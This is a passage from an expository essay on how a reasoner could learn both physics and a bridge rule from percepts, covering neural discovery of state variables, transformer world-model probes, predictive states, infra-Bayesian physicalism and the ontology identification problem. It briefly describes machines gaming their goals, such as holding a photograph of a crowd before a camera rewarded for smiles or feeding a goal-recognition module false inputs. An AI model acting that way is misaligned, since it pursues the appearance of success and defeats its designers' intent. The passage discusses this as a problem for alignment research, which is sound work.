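The affine freedom remained, and each of the five motions produced its own version of the coordinates. Udrescu and Tegmark merged these versions, then chose the shift, rotation and scale that made the five equations shortest in total. For example, a shift turns x″ = 2.236 − x into x″ = −x, where x″ is the acceleration. Turning the axes by 45° would have made the gravity equation shortest but lengthened the others. The final laws matched those used in the simulation, except for different units and a small error in one coefficient.

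This step assumes that one bridge rule covers all five sets of videos. Even then, the percepts don't favour one pair of axes over another, since the laws predict the rocket equally well after any rotation.

### Counting the variables

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find how many variables a system has from video alone, without looking for equations. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, and a network learned to predict the next pair of frames from the current pair. The researchers then examined the codes inside the network to estimate how many dimensions they occupied. If the codes lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a surface the number quadruples, and in a four-dimensional space it increases by a factor of 16.

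Hod Lipson's team reported four variables for a rigid double pendulum, which has two angles and two speeds, and six for an elastic one. Both counts are correct, but the team had rounded every estimate to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. According to the science magazine Cosmos, the unrounded figure for the double pendulum was 4.7, which Lipson, the senior author, considered "close enough". *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) lists the original method's estimates as 3.52 for the rigid pendulum and 4.46 for the elastic one, which would round to four, not six. The paper's newer method gave 4.02 and 6.00 without rounding.

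The researchers supplied the even-number rule, a piece of physics that doesn't hold for every system. For example, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) includes a fluid flowing past a cylinder, and the fluid's motion has three dimensions.

Iten and colleagues estimated how many variables are needed to describe a system by training networks with more and more variables until the error stopped falling. For one qubit, the simplest quantum system, the error stopped falling at two variables, and for a pair of qubits at six, as quantum mechanics predicts. When they left out some of the necessary measurements, the error stayed high however many variables the network had. A reasoner could take such an error as a sign that its percepts are insufficient, at least if it knows what error to expect.

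Knowing how many variables a system has doesn't identify them. Chen and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to compress the double pendulum's codes into four numbers, which gave stable long-term predictions. But they point out that a system's state variables are not unique, and the training didn't label the four numbers. To find out whether the numbers contained familiar quantities, they trained another network to calculate the pendulum's angles and speeds from them, using the true values for 30% of the data. Its errors were about 10° for the angles and about 90° and 130° a second for the speeds. The four numbers therefore contained much of this information, but the researchers needed true angles and speeds to train the network that extracted it.

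Columbia Engineering (2022) announced the result as the discovery of "Alternative Physics". That overstates the result if the four numbers can be converted into two angles and two speeds, because they then describe the same physics in different coordinates. Such coordinates can be very awkward to use without further constraints. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* describes the unconstrained state space as "highly disorganized" and obtains smoother paths by adding constraints.

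### A model that predicts orbits

These researchers either gave the law of motion its own component or looked for a small set of state variables. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has neither. It learns to predict the next item in a sequence, which it might do by working out a physics or by using some other rule. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test to distinguish the two.

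They call it an inductive-bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in one way and not another. If a model has learned the state of the world, it should use that state when it learns a new task from a few examples. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a world model that assigns a state to every sequence.
2. Make a small set of examples in which the answer depends only on the state, for instance by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
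3. Train the model further on these examples and record its answers for new sequences.
4. Repeat this with many sets of labels, and check whether sequences that lead to the same state keep getting the same answer.

Suppose a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row, and a sequence lists its moves, each "left", "right" or "stay". The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to the third position. A model that has learned about positions should give both sequences the same label in every new task. One score measures how well the model does this, and another measures how well it distinguishes sequences that lead to different positions. A perfect model scores 1 on both, and an uninformative one scores 0.

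On this task, a transformer trained on sequences of moves scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Each model's most probable next move was always legal, but this is weak evidence that a model tracks the position, because "stay" is legal everywhere.

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62. One with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on games had not made the transformer more likely to generalize based on the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues also found that models with better scores did better on new tasks about the board, such as judging which player has more pieces.

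They suggest that the models group together boards with the same legal moves. When they trained models to draw the board, the boards drawn were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real ones. Likewise, the walker's three middle positions all allow the same next moves, although they differ in what will be legal a few moves later. Percepts can therefore distinguish these positions, so the model failed because it hasn't learned everything it could from its data, not because of permanent underdetermination.

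### The wrong laws of gravity

In the main test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999). But when they adapted it to tasks based on Newtonian states (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

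The researchers then trained the transformer further to predict the strength of the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different formula every time. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The program found Newton's law in all five samples when it was run on the predictions of an oracle, the researchers' term for a comparison learner that received the true states.

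The oracle had an unfair advantage in that it received the planets' masses directly. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but its orbit around a much heavier sun hardly does, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The orbits therefore contain little evidence about a planet's mass, so even an ideal learner would have trouble calculating the force from them. But the missing masses can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas don't include the distance, which a learner can calculate from the positions.

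### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the format of the percepts. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins rather than as a number. Every bin began training with its own random code, so the codes of neighbouring bins started out no more alike than those of distant ones. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained codes, they reached an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. A model with such a poor map can't calculate the accurate distances it needs to find an inverse-square law.

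They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding a little noise to make the predictions more stable, and simplified the world to one planet and a fixed sun. The networks differed in how many past positions they could use. The table shows how well a linear formula could recover the force, and the size and shape of the orbit, from each network's internal states.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
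|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that can use only two positions has to predict the next one from something like

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

so it needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The networks with longer memories also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the networks by their predictions would have picked the one that represented the force less exactly.

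Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. They speculate that only the force-based network would cope with situations unlike its training data. A passing second star would create such a situation, because the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues looked for the force in the network's internal states but, unlike Vafa and colleagues before them, didn't test whether the network uses it in new tasks.

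The restriction to two positions also came from physics. It suits Newton's law because the law is about acceleration, and predicting an accelerating planet's next position takes two earlier ones. This is much less than giving the network the law of gravity, but a reasoner that knew no mechanics would have no obvious reason to discard the other 98 positions, especially since its predictions would get worse.

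### Reading a physics out of a network

Researchers usually look for a physical quantity in a network by training a probe, a small model that estimates the quantity from the network's internal states. They need the true values of the quantity to train the probe, and a flexible probe can do much of the calculation itself. Suppose a network stores a planet's coordinates x and y, with the sun at the origin. In a world like the simplified one above, a nonlinear probe can calculate the force as 1/(x² + y²) in suitable units, even if the network never does. The same probe would also calculate the force from a plain list of coordinates, which contains no physics.

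A linear probe can't do this calculation from x and y, but its results can also mislead. One such probe recovered the force with an R² of 0.9 from the network that seemed to be fitting ellipses. A researcher who tested only for the force might have concluded that this network had learned Newton's physics.

The inductive-bias probe avoids some of these problems because it tests how the network generalizes. Its results also don't depend on how we write down the state, since it only checks whether two sequences lead to the same one, whereas the results of ordinary probes do. In Othello, for example, they depend on whether we label each piece by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. But a low score on the inductive-bias probe doesn't prove that the network lacks the state, because the extra training might have failed to use it.

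Both kinds of probe need someone to suggest a physics first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, and think a fully automatic physicist would also need a component that searches the network for simple laws. *Pixel2Phys* (2026) looks for variables and a symbolic law in video at the same time, and calls this challenging because both are unknown. So far, networks in these experiments have recovered exact laws only for systems with a handful of variables, where the researchers could recognize the right answer.

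### Video models that predict codes

Much recent work studies far larger models that learn from video. Many use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the code of a missing or future part of the video instead of its pixels. LeJEPA, which provided one of the identifiability theorems, belongs to this family. So does V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of internet video and has an extended version that can plan a robot's movements. As *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out, these models have no decoder, so nobody can look at a reconstructed picture to see what the encoder has learned.

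Predicting codes well is also weaker evidence than predicting pixels well, because the encoder can leave out whatever is hard to predict. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that accurate prediction doesn't prove that the codes preserve the distinctions a planner needs, such as between states it can and can't reach.

The code a network learns can leave out velocity. In a common form of training, the network predicts the code of only the next frame. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that this target can't contain the velocity at that instant, whatever the encoder, because a single picture doesn't show motion. A target made of several frames could contain it. Chen and colleagues used pairs of frames for the same reason.

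Experiments on robots also suggest that predicting codes captures only part of the physical state. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) found that probes could only partly recover changes in a robot's physical state from pairs of codes. Adding training objectives based on the physical state improved both planning and the recovery of the state. *Time-JEPA* (2026) trains a model on video together with measurements such as speeds, joint positions and forces. The resulting model estimated the current state and forecast later ones better than comparable models trained only on video.

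Adding extra measurements is useful engineering, but it makes the learning problem easier because the engineers already know the bridge rules of the instruments that supply them. The model no longer has to learn its senses and its physics from scratch.

Such training can also make a model look better without improving its predictions. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model called JEPA-x on the physical state made the state easier to read from the codes, which would have raised the model's score on a probe, but did not improve its forecasts.

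## Can a reasoner do without the bridge rule, or without the physics?

A reasoner that has trouble learning both its physics and its bridge rule from the same percepts could give up one of them. It could drop the physics and learn only which percepts follow which, or it could look for a physics that needs no separate bridge rule. Detailed versions of both ideas exist.

### States made of predictions

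*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) describes the state of a system by a list of predictions about future percepts. Each prediction is about a test, and gives the probability that the reasoner will get certain percepts if it takes certain actions.

Suppose a closed box has three slots in a row, with a ball in one of them. When the reasoner shakes the box, the ball moves one slot left or right with equal probability, or stays where it is if there is a wall on that side. When the reasoner presses a button, a bell rings only if the ball is in the first slot. The ball then moves to the first slot if it is not already there. The reasoner perceives only the bell.

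The usual model would keep track of the probability that the ball is in each slot. A predictive model keeps track of two other numbers:

- a, the probability that the bell rings if the reasoner presses now,
- b, the probability that it rings if the reasoner shakes once and then presses.

After a press, a is 1 and b is 1/2. After a shake, the new a is the old b, and the new b is (1 + a)/4, where a is the old value. This is the probability of a ring after two shakes and a press. A ball in the first slot is back there after two shakes with probability 1/2, and a ball in either of the other slots gets there with probability 1/4, so the total is a/2 + (1 − a)/4 = (1 + a)/4.

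| Shakes since the last press | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.344 |

These rules have no terms for a ball or slots, but they give the right probability for every sequence of shakes, presses and rings. Littman and colleagues prove that a linear model of this kind never needs more predictions than the smallest hidden-state model has states. The box has three states, and the predictive model uses a, b and a third prediction that is always certain, which supplies the 1 in the formula.

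Littman and colleagues suggest that such states may be easier to learn than hidden ones and depend less on an accurate prior model. The reasoner can check a and b by running the tests many times, but it can never look into the slots. The coupled world that gave the same readings as the two leaking tanks was a model of this kind, because its second quantity was the reading one minute later.

Predictive states also avoid the problem that Cai, the imaginary reasoner in the grid world, had when its world consisted only of the current percept. Two moments can have the same percept but different predictions. They are then different states, so different percepts can follow them.

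### After the last percept

A pure predictor keeps all the invariants, since they depend only on the probabilities of the percepts. It can also make some predictions about things it isn't currently observing. A robot with its shutter closed can predict that it would see the furniture if it opened the shutter, so it doesn't have to treat the room as gone.

A purely predictive model has no terms for anything that no test could detect. Suppose someone is about to destroy the robot's sensors for good. Under one hypothesis, the city outside carries on as before, and under another, it burns down an hour later. The robot would get the same percepts either way, so the model doesn't represent these as two separate hypotheses.

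The machine may not even be able to represent its own destruction. In the comments under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger pointed out that Solomonoff's procedure considers only programs that keep printing digits, and that being destroyed isn't a digit. Another commenter replied that a program might find the machine's input by reading the electric field at certain points in space. Those points still have an electric field after someone smashes the machine, so the program would keep producing percepts that nobody receives. Designers could try to make the machine believe that it will go to Hell if it smashes itself, but Bensinger worried that this false belief would unpredictably affect its goals and the rest of its world view.

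### Müller's observers

The physicist Markus Müller treats percepts as the starting point for physics itself. In *Law without law* (2017), he begins with the state of an observer, written as a string of bits, and doesn't assume that there is an external world. His one postulate is that Solomonoff's kind of induction gives the actual chances of what the observer experiences next:

P(next | past) = M(past, next) / M(past),

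where M is the total weight of all the programs that print the given string. For Solomonoff these numbers were a reasoner's expectations about some process outside it. For Müller they are the chances themselves.

Such an observer might still find laws of nature. Suppose a computable law takes 10 bits to write. Since M includes a share for every computable law, it gives any set of histories at least 1/1,024 of the probability that this law gives it. So the chance that the observer's whole history is typical of the law is at least about one in a thousand, and in a typical history the chances converge on those of the law. This minimum chance is larger for shorter laws. Müller concludes that it will look to observers as if they live in an external world with simple, probabilistic laws.

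An observer may also see other people in this apparent world, and Müller asks whether they have the experiences they appear to have. He argues that the chances of what they will experience agree in the long run with the chances the observer would assign, but he allows for exceptions, which he calls probabilistic zombies.

Müller's theory gives the observer something to call a world, but only the chances of percepts determine what that world is like. For each percept, Cai's two surviving hypotheses give the same chance. If those chances are all there is, there seems to be no further fact about the upper left corner for Cai to get wrong. The underdetermination is then harmless, but only because there is no such fact. M also depends on the language the programs are written in. A reasoner could defend its language as one sensible choice among many, but it is harder to say why nature should use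 one language and not another. Müller can therefore rely only on results that hold for every universal language, as the convergence does.

### Using a theory without believing it

Bas van Fraassen proposed a milder view in 1980, which lets scientists keep their physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims at truth about the observable aspects of the world but not about the rest. On his view, to accept a theory is to believe only that it is empirically adequate, which means that everything it implies about observable things is true. Mohler and Monton (2025), in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*, add that he allows science further aims, as long as truth about the unobservable isn't one of them.

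A constructive empiricist can still take theories literally. Claims about electrons are true or false, but a scientist can use a theory that includes them without believing them. Cai could likewise calculate with whichever hypothesis was more convenient and have no opinion about the corner, instead of being 99.9% sure because of a ten-bit difference in length.

Van Fraassen's view requires more than percepts, though. He counts something as observable if we would observe it under suitable circumstances, even if nobody ever does. Dinosaurs were observable, and so is a city after a robot's sensors are gone. To decide what is observable, we need to know what kinds of things affect our senses, and van Fraassen leaves this to science. A theory of what affects our senses is a bridge rule, or a large part of one. People can start with a fairly good idea of what they can see, but a reasoner still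 learning its bridge rule doesn't yet know which parts of its physics to believe and which merely to use.

### One Earth and two legs

The case for dropping the bridge rule is that a reasoner's percepts are physical events, so a complete physics would already describe them. A reasoner that completely understood itself and the world should have beliefs that look just like the world, with no extra rules to connect the two.

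Bensinger considered this argument in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses* and did not accept it. He thought a reasoner could stop believing that sensation and the world are fundamentally different and still find it useful to represent them separately. The existence of only one world, he argued, doesn't imply that one kind of representation is best for reasoning about it. Percepts and beliefs have different functions in learning, and he thought a reasoner that confused them in its model of itself would make systematic errors.

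He knew of one approach that might get around this, updateless decision theory, but said he didn't understand it well enough to judge.

### Finding oneself by proof

Updateless decision theory grew out of a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai. The agent chooses a policy in advance, with an output for every input it might receive, and never revises its beliefs. In a comment on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, cousin_it explained how this could remove the need for a bridge rule. The agent has a prior over programs that compute whole worlds, and it knows its own program. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program maps inputs to outputs in this way, the world program will behave in that way".

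Suppose a world program simulates a room with a lamp, a camera, a chip that runs the agent's program, and a motor that opens a tap. The agent might prove that the tap opens if its program answers "left" to the input "red". To do so, it has to follow the signal from the lamp through the camera to the chip and work out which voltage in the chip stands for red. A reasoner with a bridge hypothesis would have to guess which voltage that is and test the guess. The updateless agent deduces it from the world program, and can take every copy of the chip into account if the world contains several.

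The agent still has to decide how much weight to give each world program. Cai's colour code, for example, would move from the bridge rule into the physics, as part of the wiring between the tiles and Cai's chip. Under the amended Hypothesis B, this wiring sends the signal for black when the northern tile is grey. If the wiring takes as many bits to describe as the colour code did, the odds between Cai's two hypotheses stay the same.

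cousin_it pointed out another cost, which is that the agent's goal has to refer to the basic terms of the world program. Nobody knows how to describe a paperclip in those terms. A reader suggested defining the goal by the output of a module that recognizes paperclips, with large penalties if anything alters the module. cousin_it replied that this would need a mathematical model of how agents get their percepts, and that the machine might feed the module false inputs instead of doing useful work. Such a model would bring back the bridge rule, this time in the agent's goal.

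### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is the most developed attempt to do without bridge rules. Each hypothesis covers both physics and computations. The physical part describes the possible histories of the world in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, such as atoms, fields or tennis balls. The computational part describes the possible outputs of programs, because a reasoner with limited time doesn't know what most programs would output. The two parts can depend on each other. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on its screen depends on the program's output.

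The agent can work with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judge each policy by how badly it might do under any of them. Kosoy explained the advantage to Filan with a stream of bits in which only every second bit follows a rule. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the other bits too, and if those are wrong, it may fail to learn the rule even for the bits that follow it. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave those probabilities unspecified. This suits a reasoner inside the world, which can't hold a full description of something larger than itself.

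We decide whether a universe runs a program by asking whether the physical world would be different if the program's output were different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. For a universe not to run this calculation, nothing in it can depend on the answer. Nobody can enter 7 × 9 into a working calculator or do it in their head, and no 63 objects can ever form a 7 by 9 grid.

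Whether the universe is running a program can also be a matter of probability. Suppose a lamp is on 90% of the time if the program outputs 1 and 30% of the time if it outputs 0. The two cases overlap by 30% for "on" and 10% for "off", or 40% in total. In this overlap, the output makes no difference to the lamp. The probability that the universe isn't running the program is therefore at most 40%.

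The agent locates itself in the world by applying this test to its own source code, which a program can obtain by a standard trick. The agent's program takes as input everything the agent has perceived and done so far, and outputs the next action. In Kosoy's example, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes first that its program responds to a red room by lifting the left hand, and then that its program responds by lifting the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, that world runs the agent's program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

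The agent doesn't need an address to say which of a billion similar machines it is, because the theory doesn't count copies. Kosoy defends this by asking when two computers count as one. Two servers in separate rooms may seem to be two copies, but it is less clear how many copies there are in one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or in one with thicker wires.

The test also rules out the simplest trick hypothesis, a world that is only a counter. A counter goes through the same numbers whatever the agent's program outputs, so such a world doesn't run the program and can't contain the agent. The test answers Chalmers's objection about Putnam's rock, because its result depends on what would happen in other circumstances.

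### Is the underdetermination gone?

The agent still has to learn how its physics and its computations are connected. When Filan asked whether designers must specify which physical events count as which programs, Kosoy said that the agent starts from a broad prior in which "anything goes" and narrows it down using evidence. The agent learns a link from physical states to programs instead of to percepts. One of those programs is the agent itself, and percepts are its inputs.

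We can therefore have a forecasting program supply the agent's percepts, and make the counter skip a number whenever the agent responds to a percept by lifting its left hand. The world now depends on the agent's output, so it passes the test, but it still contains almost nothing.

Kosoy and Appel give such hypotheses little weight because a description of a world built around one agent must include that agent's source code to single it out. Ordinary physics treats the agent's computer like any other object, so its description doesn't need the code. If the code takes a million bits, this makes the first description far longer. But they also note that we could measure length relative to the agent's own code, so that including it adds almost nothing. The two kinds of hypothesis might then be about equally long, at least for an agent that cares only about its own experiences. So the answer again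 depends on the language in which we measure length.

The theory doesn't help Cai with the corner either. If the worlds of Hypothesis A and the amended Hypothesis B both run Cai's program, they run it on the same inputs, so Cai's evidence supports both equally. Kosoy told Filan that it should be possible to prove a guarantee for agents that can find out which universe they are in by experiment, without losing anything: they would do as well as if they had known from the start. This guarantee would help when underdetermination is temporary, but no experiment open to Cai distinguishes its two universes.

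The agent can revise its beliefs about which physical events depend on which programs, but it can't revise the rule for what it means for a world to run a program, which its designers set. This rule is like a bridge axiom, but it is safer than the ones Bensinger criticized because it isn't stated in terms of particles or voltages and so doesn't depend on any particular physics.

The rule depends on the unusual treatment of probability. In its exact form, a program can count as not running only if we could change its output and still have something the hypothesis allows. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a program's two possible outputs, 0 and 1, a probability of exactly one half each. Changing every 0 to a 1 would make 1 certain, which the hypothesis doesn't allow, so the program counts as running. The same happens if the hypothesis gives one output a probability of 100%. With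 ordinary probabilities, then, nearly every program always counts as running, and the rule can be informative only if the agent leaves some probabilities open.

### Caring only about computations

An agent also needs preferences, and Kosoy says these threaten to bring bridge rules back. She told Filan that if an agent cares directly about physical states, its hypotheses must explain how the large, complicated things it cares about arise from quarks or fields. That explanation is a bridge rule, with the same problems. As with the towel over the camera, a strange law could be short. If a hypothesis already contains a rule for recognizing paperclips, a law that doubles a constant of nature whenever all paperclips are red adds little to its length.

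Kosoy and Appel avoid this by making the agent care only about which programs the universe runs and what they output. An agent that cares about someone's happiness would want the universe to run the computation that makes up that person's happy life. To this agent, a thing and a perfect simulation of it are therefore worth the same. Kosoy agreed with Filan that the agent couldn't prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one.

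The physics now has a much smaller role than it had at the start. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats the set of possible physical worlds only as a means of producing beliefs about computations. Kosoy has suggested that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without physical states. Such an agent avoids bridge rules partly because it no longer cares about the physical states that those rules connected to its percepts.

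### More programs are always better

The original theory also prevents the agent from wanting the universe not to run a program, though the agent can want the universe to run one. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy described it to Filan as the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

The restriction arises because the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running. Any description of the world might leave out some finer detail. There might be something smaller than quantum fields, and it might carry out computations that amount to people suffering. The agent can't assign a probability to this possibility, and it always considers the worst case. If it wants a program not to run, the worst case is that the program runs whatever the agent does.

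Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, a pleasant one in a green room and a painful one in a red room. The designers choose a loss for each outcome, where lower is better. The last column shows the highest loss still possible, given that further programs may be running unnoticed.

| What the universe is known to run | Loss the designers chose | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither experience | 3 | 8 |
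| The green room | 0 | 5 |
| The red room | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The designers thought it better for the agent to have neither experience than both, but the agent acts on the last column, so it prefers both. In general, no outcome can be worse for such an agent than the end of everything it cares about, so one that cares only about its own experiences must regard death as the worst outcome. Adding another separate world can never make things worse for such an agent.

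Many people think some lives and some worlds would be worse than nothing, so the theory doesn't seem to describe human preferences. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses, including that people aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that we should accept the result. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy wrote that the conflict with human preferences was still the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange, but the theory remained her best guess about naturalized induction.

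### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits all its mathematics to Kosoy, removes the restriction by changing the rule for when a universe runs a program. Under the old rule, it was always possible that any given program was running. The new rule, the conservative bridge transform, starts from the possibilities in which physics reveals as little as possible about programs' outputs. The agent can then be certain that some programs aren't running, so it can want them not to run.

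The new rule has a strange consequence. Suppose a program has two possible outputs, 1 and 2, and the physical world has only one possible state. If the agent has no idea what the output is, the new rule implies that the world definitely doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it has only ruled out 2, and the physical world hasn't changed, but the rule now implies that the world definitely does run the program. Under the old rule, the agent would have considered this possible from the start.

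Kosoy and Appel considered a remedy of this kind in 2021 but set it aside because they expected it to interfere with learning. The 2025 post doesn't settle whether it does. It names the lack of a connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism, and no one has yet proved how well an agent using either rule would learn. The post also proposes listing the properties that a rule of this kind should have and proving that only one rule has them all. Until someone does that, the designers have to choose between two rules that can give different answers about which programs the same world is running.

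## What does this mean for an agent that values things it never observes?

Suppose engineers want a machine to make as much diamond as possible. Soares chose this example because diamond has a simple definition in terms of atoms. The machine's score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. No percept contains this number, so the machine has to work it out from the latent states of its model.

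The engineers could instead define the goal in terms of percepts, such as how much diamond appears on the machine's camera. Soares argues against this because a machine rewarded for smiling faces on a video feed can put a photograph of a crowd in front of the camera and keep it there. Better sensors make such tricks harder, but the machine still looks for the easiest way to produce the right percepts, which may be one the engineers never considered. He cites 2002 work by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, whose program searched for a circuit that would oscillate. It found one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified the oscillations of nearby computers.

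The goal therefore has to refer to the world, and the machine has to find the carbon atoms in its own model. Soares calls this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things a model assumes to exist. A model learned from percepts has no labels such as "carbon". Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. But the correspondence may be convoluted and full of exceptions, especially if the model uses quantum mechanics.

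### A decision that no experiment can improve

Even a machine that has found the atoms in each of its hypotheses can be unable to learn which hypothesis is true. Suppose it has two joint hypotheses that are observationally equivalent, whatever the machine does. It can start a furnace in a sealed chamber. Under the first hypothesis this makes 10 diamonds, and under the second it destroys 30. If p is the probability of the first hypothesis, the expected gain is

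10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30.

| Probability of the first hypothesis | Expected gain in diamonds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −2 | Leave the furnace off |
| 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.8 | +2 | Start the furnace |

A machine in this position should usually experiment first, but here every experiment is worth nothing, because no result can change p. If a reliable test were possible, it would be worth 7 diamonds at p = 0.7, because the machine would start the furnace only if the first hypothesis was true, and 0.7 × 10 = 7.

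The decision therefore depends permanently on the prior. With a prior based on description length, if the first hypothesis is one bit shorter than the second, the odds are two to one and the expected gain is −3.3. If it is two bits shorter, the odds are four to one and the gain is +2. So a one-bit change in how the engineers write down the hypotheses can decide whether the machine starts the furnace.

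Sometimes a cautious machine has no safe option equivalent to leaving the furnace off, which can't destroy anything. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world with two actions and only one possible percept. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to a state with reward 1 and the second to a state with reward 0. Under the other hypothesis, the rewards are swapped. Nothing irreversible happens, so the agent could correct a mistake at any time, but it never finds out that it has made one. If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy gets an average reward of 1/2 per step after the start, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1.

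### Cubes of diamond in Poincaré's world

The machine with the furnace knew how many diamonds each hypothesis contained, but a goal can also lose its meaning when a machine changes models. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* describes a machine that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or clearly defined, and its new model may not mention them at all.

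Classical and quantum physics make different predictions, so the machine can at least use its percepts to choose between them. It can't do this with observationally equivalent models, such as Poincaré's two accounts of his heated sphere. If space is flat, a rod halfway from the centre to the surface is 0.75 times as long as it is at the centre. A small diamond cube one rod wide then has 0.75³, or about 0.42, of the volume it would have at the centre. Suppose the machine can make either one cube at the centre or two cubes halfway out.

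| Account | Volume of one cube at the centre | Volume of two cubes halfway out |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid rods, curved space | 1 | 2 |
| Shrinking rods, flat space | 1 | 0.84 |

A machine built to maximize the volume of diamond makes two cubes under the first account and one under the second. The designers may have written "volume" without realizing that it could mean two things, and the machine can't find out which one they meant by measuring anything. If they had told it to count carbon atoms instead, it would make two cubes under either account, because each cube contains the same number of atoms wherever it is.

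### When is a goal safe?

Counting atoms works here because it gives the same answer on both accounts. In general, let U(T, B, π) be the expected value of following the policy π if the physics is T and the bridge rule is B. A goal is safe from both problems if

U(T, B, π) = U(T′, B′, π)

for every policy π and every pair of observationally equivalent hypotheses (T, B) and (T′, B′). The machine's prior may divide its belief between the two in any proportion, but this has no effect on the expected value. The machine also doesn't need to translate its goal from one model to the other, since it can calculate the value in either. Its prior still affects how it weighs hypotheses that are not equivalent, but percepts can correct that.

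An agent can choose between policies if all equivalent hypotheses rank them in the same order. For example, an agent that cannot learn how many litres a tank holds can still fill it if every equivalent hypothesis implies that opening a tap makes the tank fuller.

If the bridge rule can be anything, hardly any goals pass. A counter whose bridge rule contains a forecasting program is equivalent to a world full of lamps and diamonds, but the counter contains neither. The goals that pass depend only on the probabilities of percepts, including percepts the agent would have if it went and looked. More goals pass if the reasoner may assume something about its senses or its physics.

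| Goal | With any bridge rule | What would make it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hear a bell after every press of a button | Passes | Nothing more |
| Keep the slower of two leaking tanks as full as possible | Fails | A fixed, linear bridge rule, and knowledge that neither tank affects the other |
| Keep the upper left corner of Cai's grid white | Fails | A colour code that treats all directions alike, if Hypothesis A and the amended Hypothesis B are the only candidates |
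| Protect a city after the agent's sensors are gone | Fails | An assumption about the physics, such as that its laws stay the same |

Restricting only the bridge rules cannot help with the last goal, because the agent has stopped receiving percepts by the time the city burns or survives.

### Kosoy's imperceptible rewards

Kosoy avoids the problem by allowing only rewards that satisfy the condition. In her example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to a charity that fights malaria in Africa. Alice may never see the people she helps, but an observer could check whether they survive. Kosoy contrasts this with caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves exactly the same whether or not the Monster exists.

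Kosoy defines rewards on what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future percepts for every sequence of actions the agent could take, much like the predictive states of Littman, Sutton and Singh. If no experiment can distinguish two states of a model, they are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

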